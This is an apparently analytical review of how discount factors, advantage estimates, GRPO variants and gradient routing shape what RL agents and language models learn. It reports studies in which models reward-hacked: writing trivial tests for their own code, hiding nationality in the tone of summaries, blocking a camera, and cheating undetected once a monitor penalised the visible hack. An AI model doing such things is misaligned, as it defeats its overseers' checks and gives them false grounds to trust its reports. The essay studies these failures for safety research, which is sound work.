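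Brown and Young first tested whether an agent's choices were consistent with each other. They gave each object a score, as in chess ratings, so that the probability of choosing object A over object B depended only on the difference between their scores. They fitted the scores to three quarters of an agent's choices and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted the preferred object 89.73% of the time. Training did not require this consistency, since each training maze had only one object that earned a reward. Because the scores were fitted to the agent's own choices, this figure does not measure how well its training predicts those choices.

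Shape usually influenced choices more than colour, and crosses had the strongest effect. An agent trained on a red cross mainly pursued crosses, but one trained on a red diamond mainly pursued red things. Black had the weakest effect, probably because the maze walls were also black.

Values learned early in training persisted. An agent trained to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross still pursued blue objects and diamonds after the second stage. Existing values could also block new ones. An agent trained to reach a red diamond and then a red cross came to value red more strongly, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. Both patterns held on average across the two-stage agents. Reversing the order of two goals that shared a feature could therefore change the agent's final preferences considerably.

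The advantage formula helps explain blocking. An agent that already pursues red things will reach a red cross without learning anything about crosses. Its actions go about as well as the critic predicts, so their advantages are small and the new shape gets little credit. In some of these runs, the agent's reward did not dip when the goal changed.

### How latent policy gradients work

To predict preferences from the training history alone, Brown and Young replaced the network's 4.8 million weights with a list of ten numbers, w, and simulated training on them. They call this method latent policy gradients.

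Each object has a list of features, φ, with an entry for each of four colours and six shapes. A red cross has a 1 for red, a 1 for cross and a 0 everywhere else. The value of an object is

v = φ · Sw,

where S, the saliency matrix, is a table of numbers that stays fixed during the simulated training. Multiplying S by w gives a value for each feature, and the value of a red cross is the value of red plus the value of cross. If the cross is the only object in the maze, the simulated agent goes for it with probability p = sigmoid(v).

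The simulation then adjusts w to make the agent reach its goal more often, with a small bonus for remaining uncertain. The size of that bonus depends on a number τ. Without a distractor, the gradient is

(1 − τv) × p(1 − p) × Sᵀφ,

where Sᵀ is S with its rows and columns swapped. The first factor reaches zero when v = 1/τ, so learning stops there. If a stage runs to that point, the values of the features change by

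(1/τ − v₀) × SSᵀφ / (φ · SSᵀφ),

where v₀ is what the goal was worth at the start of the stage. The first bracket is how much value the goal still has to gain. The rest divides that gain among the features. In the fitted model, the entries of SSᵀ that control how fast each feature gains value are 8.9 for cross, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamond and 1.6 for black. Other entries make training on one feature raise or lower the value of another.

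Geometrically, w is a point in a ten-dimensional space. The points where the goal is worth exactly 1/τ form a flat surface, and training moves w to the nearest point on it. A second stage then moves w from there to the nearest point on the second goal's surface. Each of these moves is a projection. Because w moves only the shortest distance to the second surface, it keeps much of what the agent learned in the first stage.

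The fitted value of 1/τ is 1.43. If every value starts at zero and each stage runs to its end, the formula gives these final values:

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 | −0.08 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.75 |

In the second row, the red cross already has a value of 0.60 when the second stage begins, so its value can rise by only 0.83, and crosses end up with just over a third of the value they have in the first row. In the third row, the value of blue falls only from 0.82 to 0.75 during the second stage, because training on a red cross lowers it only slightly.

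### What the method predicted

The model has 57 adjustable numbers, which Brown and Young fitted to the agents' choices. They measured its error as a distance between the predicted and actual probabilities, where 0 is a perfect match. In the hardest test, they fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training and used it to predict the preferences of agents with two. The error was 0.185, compared with 0.378 for treating every outcome as equally likely and 0.264 for a version that considered only the last goal. A model fitted only to agents trained without distractors also predicted the preferences of agents trained with them, with an error of 0.154, compared with 0.366 for equal probabilities.

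When fitted to all the agents, the model correctly identified an agent's preferred object from its training history 87.71% of the time. This fell to 79.03% when Brown and Young excluded the episodes in which the agent reached neither object. A version without the order of the training stages did almost as well, at 87.10% and 78.58%, so order mattered less overall than the most striking examples suggest.

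A theory of structural credit could be useful for explaining the saliency matrix, S. SSᵀ determines how far training on one object changes the response to another, as K did for a language model's answers in the selection equations. Brown and Young estimated S from behaviour rather than deriving it from the learning rule. All their agents used PPO with γ = 0.95, λ = 0.9 and the same type of network. Retraining the agents with a different λ and fitting S again could show whether the credit rule changes which features agents come to value.

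### What is left to the seed

Brown and Young trained only one agent per training history, so they cannot say how much another seed would have changed any particular agent. They argue that the many similar histories partly make up for this. If luck had determined most preferences, a model with 57 numbers could not have predicted 298 agents so well.

We can put a rough limit on the role of luck. The model had an error of 0.151 when fitted to all the agents. The lowest possible error for any model that adds up feature values is 0.125, and reaching it requires separate values for each agent. The gap of 0.026 includes both the seed's effects on feature values and the model's own mistakes, and it is small compared with the error of 0.368 from assigning equal probabilities.

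The two studies also differed in how much the random seed could affect which feature an agent learned to follow. Yellow appears equally in the red and green channels, so nothing in the training of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents on black backgrounds clearly favoured one channel over the other. Brown and Young avoided that ambiguity by using red, green and blue objects, which each appeared in a single channel. Their agents mostly chose between features of unequal strength, such as a cross and the colour black. Most seeds should produce similar results when one feature is much easier to learn than the other. If two features are about equally easy to learn, a researcher may be able to predict that about half of the agents will follow each one, but not which agents.

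The two studies reached different conclusions about whether colour or shape matters more, but this is little evidence about credit assignment, because they differed in the network, the colours and the image size as well as in γ and λ. In the largest of the original mazes, objects could shrink to between one and four pixels, which left hardly any shape to learn. In Brown and Young's mazes, each object was drawn in a square of 16 by 16 pixels.

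Luck can also hide the effect of a deliberate change in training. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained language models with two different rewards, using three seeds for each. The effect it measured ranged from −0.070 to 0.110 with one reward and from 0.063 to 0.110 with the other, so the seeds made more difference than the reward. An experimenter who compared two credit rules with one run each could easily mistake luck for an effect of the rule.

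### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

Developers could try to prevent goal misgeneralization by changing the training objective. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) first explains why ordinary training allows it. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the true goal and the proxy call for different behaviour in only 1% of training levels. An agent that always pursues the proxy then loses at most 0.01 in average return, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average may well produce this agent.

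Their alternative uses regret, which is the best possible return on a level minus the return the agent actually gets. A second program, the adversary, searches for levels with high regret, and the agent trains to keep its regret low on those levels. If a mouse always runs to the corner, the adversary can choose levels where the cheese is somewhere else. An ideal agent that can see the whole level could have zero regret everywhere. An agent whose worst-case regret is at most 0.01 loses at most 0.01 in average return on any mix of levels, however rare those levels were in the original training data. This guarantee requires an adversary that can find the levels that expose a wrong goal, and a reward that is correct on those levels.

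Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three grid mazes. In the corner maze and a version of keys and chests, ordinary training led to the proxy goal until about 10% of levels separated the two goals. In the third maze, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, about 1% was enough to prevent this. To make the agent more likely to learn the dish as a proxy, the researchers encoded the dish's position six times in the agent's input and the cheese's only once. For the lever agent, six copies of an input would have six times the influence of one.

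The regret-based methods kept a store of levels with high estimated regret and trained on those. In the corner maze, all of them produced agents that went for the cheese when only 1% of the original levels separated the goals. The most flexible method also edited stored levels to make similar ones. When the researchers gave it the exact best return for each level, it worked in all three mazes at every nonzero percentage they tried, down to 0.001%.

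In practice, an adversary usually has to estimate the best possible return on a level. The researchers used the highest return the agent had ever achieved on that level. This estimate failed in keys and chests because the agent seldom did well by chance on levels with few chests, so the adversary underestimated its regret there. The flexible method then did worse than ordinary training.

Every method assigned credit within levels the same way, using PPO with γ = 0.999 and λ = 0.95, and the methods differed in which levels the agent trained on. These credit settings may still have affected the results. With γ = 0.999, a 20-step detour to pick up a useless key reduces the value of the next chest by only 2%, as long as the mouse doesn't run out of time. With γ = 0.95, the same detour would reduce it by 64%, which would create much stronger training pressure against collecting keys for their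 own sake.

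## Experiments that change how far ahead credit reaches

A few experiments have kept the reward the same and changed how many steps back credit for it can reach, though nobody seems to have retrained the key-collecting mouse with a lower γ. The most extreme version sets γ to 0, so each action gets credit only for the reward that immediately follows it. An agent trained this way should not learn to give up reward now to get more later.

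### Agents trained to ignore the future

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether short-sighted training keeps systems from improving their scores by changing the people they serve. For example, a news recommender graded on predicting clicks can improve its score by learning to predict its readers better or by driving away the readers who are hard to predict. Short-sighted training should discourage driving readers away, because the benefits come later than the recommendations that cause them.

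Their simplest test for trial-and-error learners is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own past. At each step the agent cooperates or defects, and its reward also depends on its previous move:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the current reward and takes 1 from the next one. An agent that always defects earns −0.5 per step, and one that always cooperates earns 0. Cooperating is therefore the better policy if γ is above 0.5, and defecting is better below that. Krueger and colleagues used policy gradient with γ = 0, and their agents almost always learned to defect.

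They then added population-based training, an outer loop that engineers use to tune learning rates. It trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20%. The reward and the agents' own update rule stayed the same, but many of the agents now cooperated, especially in large populations with frequent copying.

This happens, for example, if the outer loop makes copies after every step. Suppose five agents all cooperate until one starts to defect. Its reward rises to 0.5, so the outer loop copies it over one of the others. One step later, the first defector is playing against its own defection and earns −0.5, while the cooperators still earn 0. The same happens to the copy a step after that, and the outer loop soon replaces both with cooperators.

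Krueger and colleagues suspected two causes of the cooperation and tested them separately. In one control, the outer loop used policy gradient to maximise the agent's total reward over the last few steps. Cooperation appeared only when this window was longer than one step, so having the outer loop maximise reward over a longer period is enough to produce it.

The other control had no outer loop. It used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and usually takes the one with the higher estimate. With γ = 0, each estimate was the average reward the agent had received when taking that action. An agent that tends to repeat itself mostly cooperates after cooperating, for a reward of 0, and defects after defecting, for −0.5, so its averages credit the current move with the effect of the previous one. In 10 of 30 runs the agent mostly cooperated, but only because the researchers had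 given it an invented initial memory of a bad result from defecting. Without such a memory, it always learned to defect.

The researchers also simulated a news service in which showing readers an article made them more interested in its topic, and readers who liked what they saw came back more often. Adding an outer loop that copied the most accurate recommenders made accuracy rise faster, but also made the readers' interests and the mix of readers change faster. Among recommenders more than 60% accurate, those trained with the outer loop had changed their readers more than equally accurate ones trained without it.

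Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the agents through separate copies of the environment. An agent that cooperates then leaves the benefit to whichever agent takes its place. In the prisoner's dilemma, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, although small populations with very frequent copying still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping made no clear difference in the news service. The researchers think it is unsuitable there because the copies of the environment become different over time, and a recommender that suits one may not suit another.

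Setting γ to 0 therefore limits only the credit that passes through the agent's own update rule. A company that trains several models and keeps the one with the best results after a month also selects over a longer period, though choosing once among a few models is much weaker selection than copying winners throughout training. We can't learn much from the prisoner's dilemma about what the agents valued, because each agent's policy was a single number that set its probability of defecting. An agent could acquire a habit of cooperating but could not represent the future reward that made cooperation beneficial.

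### Credit for one step at a time

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) deliberately shortened the reach of credit in both language models and small agents. They wanted to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent takes several steps to earn a high reward in a way its designers would not want, such as tampering with a test before taking it. Their method, developed at Google DeepMind, is called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (MONA). Each action gets credit only for its own reward, but that reward can include an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer has to make this judgement without seeing the action's results.

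In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model graded whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. The reward for the code depended mainly on how many of the model's own tests it passed. The two training methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the test-writing step was also credited with the reward the code later earned.

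The grade for the tests counted for a tenth as much as the reward for the code. Suppose the grader gives full marks to both a trivial set of tests and a thorough one, and the model's code passes all the trivial tests but only 70% of the thorough ones. With ordinary training and no discounting, writing the trivial tests gets a credit of 0.1 + 1 = 1.1, and writing the thorough tests gets 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8. With MONA both get 0.1, so training neither favours nor discourages the trivial tests.

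After about 500 updates, the ordinary model was reward hacking. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times with an already sorted list, then submitted code that returned its input unchanged, while the MONA model sorted the list. Across ten runs of each method, the ordinary models earned more of the measured reward but did worse on thorough tests that the researchers had withheld.

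In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application using only the summary. In this artificial dataset, the "correct" decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched their cash flow only 70% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, the best possible average without using nationality is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA model averaged about 0.4, while the ordinary model did better by learning to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries. For example, it described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one.

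The researchers confirmed this by changing only the nationality on each application. The ordinary model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's barely changed. This is good evidence that extending credit further ahead changed what the decisions depended on. It is weaker evidence about values, since a model can use nationality as a cue without wanting anything beyond the decision.

The model's earlier training mattered too. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality instead of penalising it. The ordinary model still hid the information in its tone, probably because it was already reluctant to mention nationality and so rarely tried that easier strategy.

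### Varying the horizon

The third experiment covered many more steps. An agent on a small grid earned a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, so the agent was supposed to push in only one. But it could block the camera's view with one box and then push both boxes in.

Farquhar and colleagues varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised while giving it the same kind of approval. With accurate approval, an agent that optimised a single step pushed in one box, and agents with longer horizons increasingly learned to block the camera. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but at some horizons it still performed well without hacking. When blocking the camera took more boxes, and so more steps, hacking appeared only at longer horizons.

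In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) analysed the data that Farquhar and colleagues released for neural-network agents on this task. After ordinary training, the hacking rate was 91.5%. After training with MONA, it was 0%, and the agents behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. This difference overstates what short credit can do alone, because the approval used in MONA came from a policy that already solved the task as intended.

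Shortening how far ahead credit reaches can also change what an agent tries, and so which data it learns from. To check whether this explained the result, Farquhar and colleagues started MONA training from an agent that always blocked the camera. The agent unlearned this hack in about as many steps as a new agent needed to learn the intended behaviour. MONA must therefore have done more than keep the agent from discovering the hack.

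Extending credit further ahead does not always produce the long-range strategy it rewards. In an experiment with repeated auctions, the researchers expected two agents with ordinary training to take turns winning at very low prices, since both would earn more that way. The agents tried various ways of coordinating, including opening bids that secretly revealed how much they could pay. But they eventually returned to bidding up to their limits, as agents trained with MONA did. The researchers blame problems with the training setup and treat the result as inconclusive.

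### The cost of relying on an overseer

MONA's main drawback is that the agent will not learn good strategies that the overseer cannot recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's Move 37 against Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a mistake. An overseer who agreed would have given the move little approval, and the later win could not have raised that approval. The researchers do not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and fix those systems' hacks. MONA also does not prevent hacks that take only one step, such as writing code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer.

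In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues tried to improve the overseer's judgement by showing it what happens next. They passed each summary to a frozen copy of the model and used the reward for that copy's decision as the approval. The hidden references to nationality came back, because credit for the final decision was reaching the summary again, this time through the approval. The outer loop let later rewards affect agents with γ = 0 in much the same way.

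Heath tried to replace the ideal approval in the camera task with classifiers trained to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour or to hacking. The best-performing agent never hacked, but did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath's agents trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so they may have been too incompetent to hack. We don't yet know whether learned approval would prevent hacking in a capable agent.

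### Why a shorter horizon can earn more

When data is limited, an agent trained with a low γ can do better in the long run than one trained with a high γ. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) studied agents that estimate how their environment works from a limited sample and then plan as if the estimate were correct. If such an agent overestimates the reward for staying in some state by 0.1 per step, it overestimates the total by 0.1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.99 but only 0.5 at γ = 0.8. A low γ makes the agent ignore some real future reward, but it also greatly reduces the effect of these errors.

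Jiang and colleagues also proved that γ controls how many policies the agent is choosing among. With the rewards fixed, these are the policies that would be optimal under some possible set of rules for moving between states. At γ = 0 there is only one, which takes the highest immediate reward everywhere (assuming no ties). Raising γ can add policies but never removes any. With ten states and two actions, the number reaches at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies when γ is high enough. Having more policies to choose from gives the agent more chances to overfit, meaning to pick a policy that only looks good because of flukes in its data.

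They tested this on 1,000 randomly generated tasks of that size and scored each agent's plan with γ = 0.99. On average, the best γ for planning was well below 0.99, and it rose as the agents got more data.

Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, found an exact equivalent of lowering γ in temporal-difference learning. If γₑ is the discount that the designer actually cares about and γ is a lower one used in training, the error that drives each update can be rewritten as

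r + γV(s′) − V(s) = (γ/γₑ) × [(γₑ/γ)r + γₑV(s′) − V(s) − ((γₑ − γ)/γ)V(s)].

The right-hand side is an update with the higher discount, slightly larger rewards, a slightly lower learning rate and an extra final term that pulls every estimate towards zero. This term's coefficient is 0.1 when γₑ = 0.99 and γ = 0.9. Lowering the discount is therefore the same as keeping it high and penalising large estimates, a standard way to prevent overfitting.

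In simulated robots with at most 200,000 steps of experience, Amit and colleagues found that training with a lower discount factor γ could increase the total undiscounted reward. The best γ was around 0.99 with the most data and generally lower with less data, though it varied a lot between tasks. In their smaller experiments, lowering γ helped less when the data covered some states much more thoroughly than others.

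Neither study tested what the agents would pursue in a new situation. But the equivalence makes it risky to infer an agent's goals from its γ. One engineer might lower γ because only the near future matters, and another might penalise large estimates because the data are scarce. With matching settings, both would get the same critic.

### The missing experiment

The obvious test would vary γ, λ or the baseline, keep the reward and training levels the same, and then test the trained agents' goals off-distribution. No published experiment appears to do this. The large literature on tuning these settings could easily contain one, but those studies mostly measure reward on the original task.

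The closest experiment, in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), varied the length of training episodes. Agents earned reward for eating apples while monsters attacked them. They could pick up shields, and a monster that ran into a shielded agent was destroyed along with the shield. Trained agents had often destroyed all the monsters by step 25, after which shields were useless. The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them over longer periods. The agent trained on 25-step episodes had little experience without monsters, and it tended to keep collecting shields once the monsters were gone. The agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200-step episodes.

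The researchers attribute the improvement to more varied training, since longer episodes include time after the monsters are gone. But a longer episode also lets an action get credit for rewards that arrive more than 25 steps later. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could train every agent on 200-step episodes and cut off credit after 25 steps for half of them. If the agents with the cutoff also stopped collecting useless shields, variety would be the better explanation.

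### Long-range behaviour from short-range training

Limiting credit to a short range might reliably change behaviour in such tests without producing agents with short-range aims. Language models learn to predict one token at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs. Farquhar and colleagues use this example and accept that an agent trained with MONA can still act on long-range plans.

MONA is designed to teach plans that pay off later. Take an agent that can have a reward of 1 now or a reward of 3 after ten steps. With γ = 0 and no approval, training favours the 1. If the overseer adds 3 to the reward for choosing to wait, training favours waiting, even though that choice gets no credit for the delayed reward itself. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, with a perfect overseer, MONA would learn a policy that is optimal over the full horizon. An agent with γ = 0 could therefore behave identically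 in training to one with γ = 1.

MONA resembles ordinary training with λ = 0, with the overseer in place of the critic. But a critic learns from outcomes, so credit for a distant reward eventually reaches early actions, whereas MONA's overseer never learns from what the agent achieves. MONA therefore restricts the source of the agent's foresight, which can still extend as far ahead as the overseer's.

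An agent might also have had long-range aims before this training began. Farquhar and colleagues cite Richard Ngo, who questioned the value of short-sighted training in 2020, and acknowledge that a model with an established character may pursue hacks that its reinforcement learning never encouraged. If such a model received full approval at every step while it waited for an opportunity, MONA would not train it to change. An agent could also find a long hack by accident because the first part earned a high short-term reward. Farquhar and colleagues think this is much less likely than finding the hack by optimising for it, which seems right for complicated hacks.

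The objection refutes the claim that an agent trained with γ = 0 will care only about the present. But it is consistent with a narrower claim, that short-horizon credit stops training from favouring a strategy whose only advantage is a later reward that no overseer anticipated. The coding, loan and camera experiments support the narrower claim, at least in the settings where the agents trained.

What a MONA agent values is a separate question, which a small change to the experiments could address. An experimenter could use step-by-step approval to train an agent to follow a long route to a goal, then stop training and block the route. An agent that had come to value the goal should look for another route, if it can plan one, while an agent that had learned only to take the approved steps would keep trying the blocked one.

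## Language-model experiments that change which tokens and weights get credit

GRPO gives every token in a language model's response the same advantage, whether or not the token was useful. The checker usually scores only the final answer, so the score doesn't show which tokens helped.

Two tokens with the same advantage can get updates of different sizes, because the update raises a chosen token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave it. A token with a probability of 0.99 gets a fiftieth of the increase that a token with a probability of 0.5 gets. This concentrates learning on the points where the model could easily have written something else, but many of those choices don't matter. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) estimated a model's chance of solving competition maths problems before and after each step of its reasoning, and found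 that most steps made little or no difference. Over many answers, the updates to irrelevant choices mostly cancel, except for habits that happen to be more common in successful answers.

### Dividing by length

GRPO in its original form also divides each answer's contribution by the answer's length. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58, each token gets −0.0058 in a 100-token answer and −0.00058 in a 1,000-token answer. The ordinary policy gradient would give every token the full −0.58, because the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. With the division, training discourages long wrong answers too weakly and encourages long correct answers too weakly, so the model should drift towards shorter correct answers and longer wrong ones.

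Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, proposed a version of GRPO called Dr. GRPO, which drops both this division and the division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. They trained the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B on maths problems with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. Answers grew longer with both as the reward rose, but with GRPO they kept growing even when the reward was hardly improving, while Dr. GRPO limited their growth. On five maths benchmarks, Dr. GRPO made wrong answers substantially shorter without reducing the model's accuracy. It also limited the growth in length on a Llama model with three billion parameters.

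Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3-Base already wrote "wait" and checked its work before any reward training. That model was the starting point for the best-known example of answers growing longer during reward training, which many researchers had interpreted as a sign that the training teaches models to reflect. Part of the cause was a division in the code, but a developer who watched answers lengthen might conclude that the model had come to value careful thought. Liu and colleagues found the same division in five popular open-source implementations of PPO, although the PPO formula doesn't include it.

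The change affected style and efficiency, and nobody tested whether either model pursued length for its own sake. The experiment also removed two divisions at once. Each model learned from its own answers, so their training data soon diverged. In *RL in Name Only?* (2025), training data also affected output length. Models that learned from both correct and incorrect answers wrote longer outputs than models that learned only from correct ones.

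The effect may be small early in training. *R²PO* (2026) reports that 100 steps of GRPO lengthened a model's wrong answers from 281 to 295 tokens on average and left its correct answers at 212. This fits the prediction, but the test used only 100 problems, so the difference could be chance. Accuracy seems to depend much less on the division. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on only correct answers with training on only wrong ones, and found the same performance trends after switching to the unbiased formula. By November 2026, the practical guide *What Broke & Why* was recommending Dr. GRPO to engineers whose models' answers lengthen without becoming more accurate.

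### Rewarding steps or outcomes

Grading each step is a more direct way to credit the useful parts of an answer. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) compared this with grading only the final answer, and measured both wrong final answers and faulty reasoning. Grading only the final answer was enough to keep wrong answers low, and it needed fewer labels. Feedback on the steps, or a learned approximation of it, helped keep reasoning errors low.

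Here the type of feedback changed how sound the reasoning was, which is closer to what a developer cares about than answer length is. However, a person who marks a step as wrong supplies information that the final answer doesn't contain, so step feedback changes the reward as well as the division of credit. The extra information could explain the whole improvement. MONA's approval of each action has the same ambiguity, because the overseer adds its own foresight.

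### Estimating value from the middle of an answer

VinePPO changes temporal credit without requiring new judgements of the steps. A language model can restart from any point in an answer when prompted with the text up to that point. Kazemnejad and colleagues had the model write nine new continuations from the start of each reasoning step and used the share that reached the correct answer to estimate the value at that point. A step's advantage is the value after it minus the value before it. If two of nine continuations succeed from the start of a step and eight of nine succeed from its end, every token in that step gets an advantage of 6/9, or 0.67. If the next step leaves the share at eight of nine, its tokens get an advantage of zero.

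Standard PPO trains a critic to estimate these values. VinePPO estimated them differently but kept PPO's reward and settings, including those that Kazemnejad and colleagues had tuned for PPO, so the comparison isolates the effect of the value estimates. They trained models with 1.1 billion and seven billion parameters on grade-school and competition maths. VinePPO had the highest test accuracy for both models on both datasets, ahead of PPO, GRPO and several simpler methods, and its lead was larger on the harder problems. It also had higher test accuracy than the others at the same training accuracy, so it was not just memorising the training problems faster.

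Each VinePPO update took up to five times as long as a PPO update for the small model and up to twice as long for the larger one. But VinePPO needed far fewer updates, so it matched PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time for the small model and about two thirds for the larger one.

PPO did worse because its critic estimated values poorly. Kazemnejad and colleagues showed the seven-billion-parameter model's critic five possible next steps, used 256 continuations from each to determine which was best, and checked whether the critic gave that step the highest value. For most of training, it did little better than chance. Its errors also grew towards the end of a solution, perhaps because early steps resemble ones it has seen and later steps are more varied. The critic's inaccuracy helps explain why GRPO loses so little by doing without one.

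Alternatively, VinePPO may have done better simply because it had more data. All the methods trained on the same number of answers, but VinePPO also checked nine continuations from every step and used the results in its updates. Accuracy rose as the number of continuations went from one to three to nine, which both explanations predict. More precise credit and more data are hard to separate here because VinePPO uses the extra data to make credit more precise.

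VinePPO improved efficiency and skill, but Kazemnejad and colleagues measured only final answers. The method does not itself reward sound reasoning. If two mistakes cancel out, the second may earn credit because it makes the answer correct. In a coding task with a faulty test, deciding to exploit the fault would raise the share of continuations that pass, so that step would get a large advantage. Assigning credit more precisely to each step could then teach cheating faster than GRPO does.

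### Choosing which weights learn

Structural credit is harder to change, because backpropagation normally determines it. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, let the experimenter intervene. In its simplest form, the update for weight j becomes

Δθⱼ = α × mⱼ × A × ∂ log π(a | s)/∂θⱼ,

where the mask mⱼ is a number that the experimenter sets according to the kind of data. A mask of 1 gives the usual update and a mask of 0 leaves the weight alone. The whole network still takes part in producing the answer. If the lever agent's tone weight had a mask of 0, its first rewarded press would raise only the lamp's weight. It would then press with probability 0.56 for the lamp alone and still 0.5 for the tone alone.

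Cloud and colleagues tested gradient routing on an agent in a five-by-five grid with a diamond and a ghost. They wanted the agent to go to the diamond, but they could check which object it had reached only if the object's square was under oversight. The agent could see which squares were under oversight. Its network had a diamond module, a ghost module, and a gate that mixed their outputs. When the agent reached an object under oversight, the update changed that object's module but not the other, and trained the gate to activate the matching module. All other episodes updated the network normally. After training, the researchers switched off the ghost module.

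The resulting agent headed for diamonds even when neither square was under oversight. With 5% of squares overseen, it did about as well as the other methods with six times as much oversight. An agent penalized for reaching overseen ghosts learned to avoid them and go to nearby unoverseen ghosts. An agent trained only on episodes the researchers could check never learned the task.

These agents had access to the same labels, so the labels alone cannot explain the difference. But the comparison also changed the reward, because the penalty made the reward depend on the labels, while routing used them only to choose which weights to update. The experiment is relevant to goals because the agent had to choose between two objects in random layouts. However, the trained network could still pursue both. Routing determined which weights held each tendency, and the researchers then chose one tendency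 by switching the other off. They didn't test whether the agent would stop going to the diamond if it were devalued.

Routing can also affect data that nobody labelled. Cloud and colleagues trained a language model so that predictions of the word "California" updated only the weights feeding one number in its internal activity. That number also came to represent Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, which they had not routed. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. Once a part of the network has learned something useful, it contributes to predictions on related data, leaving less error for other parts to learn from.

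In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a version that masks the weights' gradients directly. They used it to confine biology knowledge to part of a model trained on Wikipedia, then deleted that part. This removed more biology knowledge for a given loss of general knowledge than filtering out the biology articles, with a 6% compute penalty. In smaller models trained on English and Spanish stories, unlabelled Spanish text mainly updated the part reserved for Spanish, as absorption predicts. Both experiments changed the models' knowledge rather than their values.

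### Routing reward hacking into a part that can be deleted

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied gradient routing to models that learn to cheat. Their method, GRAFT, freezes a language model's original weights and adds two sets of new neurons, one of them called the "forget" neurons. A monitor checks each answer for cheating but never changes the reward. If it detects cheating, GRAFT trains only the forget neurons on that answer, at double strength. Otherwise, it trains both sets. The researchers delete the forget neurons before deployment.

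In the main test, Qwen3-8B had to combine given numbers to reach a target number, and return one program with its solution and another to test it. It earned full reward if the solution passed its own test. It could cheat by writing a test that always passes, dropping the rule that each number can be used only once, or substituting an easier problem. The monitor could detect only the tests that always pass.

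With ordinary GRPO, the model replaced the test in most of its answers. A penalty for detected cheating stopped this completely, but the model then removed the rule about reusing numbers in about 26% of its answers. A developer relying on the monitor would have thought this model was honest. With GRAFT, the model replaced the test in up to 38% of its answers before the researchers deleted the forget neurons. Afterwards, it almost never cheated in any way. On a version of the task where cheating was impossible, its success rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

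As a control, Ward and colleagues gave a model the same extra neurons, let both sets learn from every answer and then deleted one set. The model still cheated in about 22% of its answers. The effect of deleting neurons therefore depends on which answers updated them.

The data could still explain much of this result. While the forget neurons were active, the model earned its reward by replacing the test, so it had little to gain from other ways of cheating and did not adopt them. The remaining neurons then had almost no undetected cheating to learn from. Ward and colleagues call this preempting exploration.

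Their last experiment rules that out, because the data were fixed. They trained Qwen3-32B to imitate recorded attempts at programming tasks, half of which involved cheating, and labelled only a fifth of the cheating attempts. They then told the models to cheat on new tasks. The GRAFT model never did. The original model and a model trained only on the honest attempts each cheated about 30% of the time, and a model with the same extra neurons but no routing cheated about 80% of the time. The GRAFT model solved as many tasks honestly as the model trained only on honest attempts.

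This is strong evidence that structural credit can change a disposition when the data stay the same. The remaining neurons must have suppressed the cheating, because the original model could already cheat when told to and its weights stayed frozen, so deleting the forget neurons could not have removed the behaviour. The remaining neurons might have learned this because they had to produce honest answers while the forget neurons pushed towards cheating.

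The evidence is limited because each method had only one training run, the test had 99 tasks, and the models learned by imitation, not from reward. Without the instruction to cheat, models trained with most of the methods cheated less than about 5% of the time, so the differences between methods were unclear. A model that won't cheat when told to may also have become worse at following instructions. None of these tests distinguishes a model that values honest solutions from one with a very reliable habit of writing them.

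GRAFT can fail as well. If the model cheats in every answer during training, it has no honest answers to learn from. Useful skills can also end up in the forget neurons and be lost when those neurons are removed.

### Honest answers with suspicious reasoning

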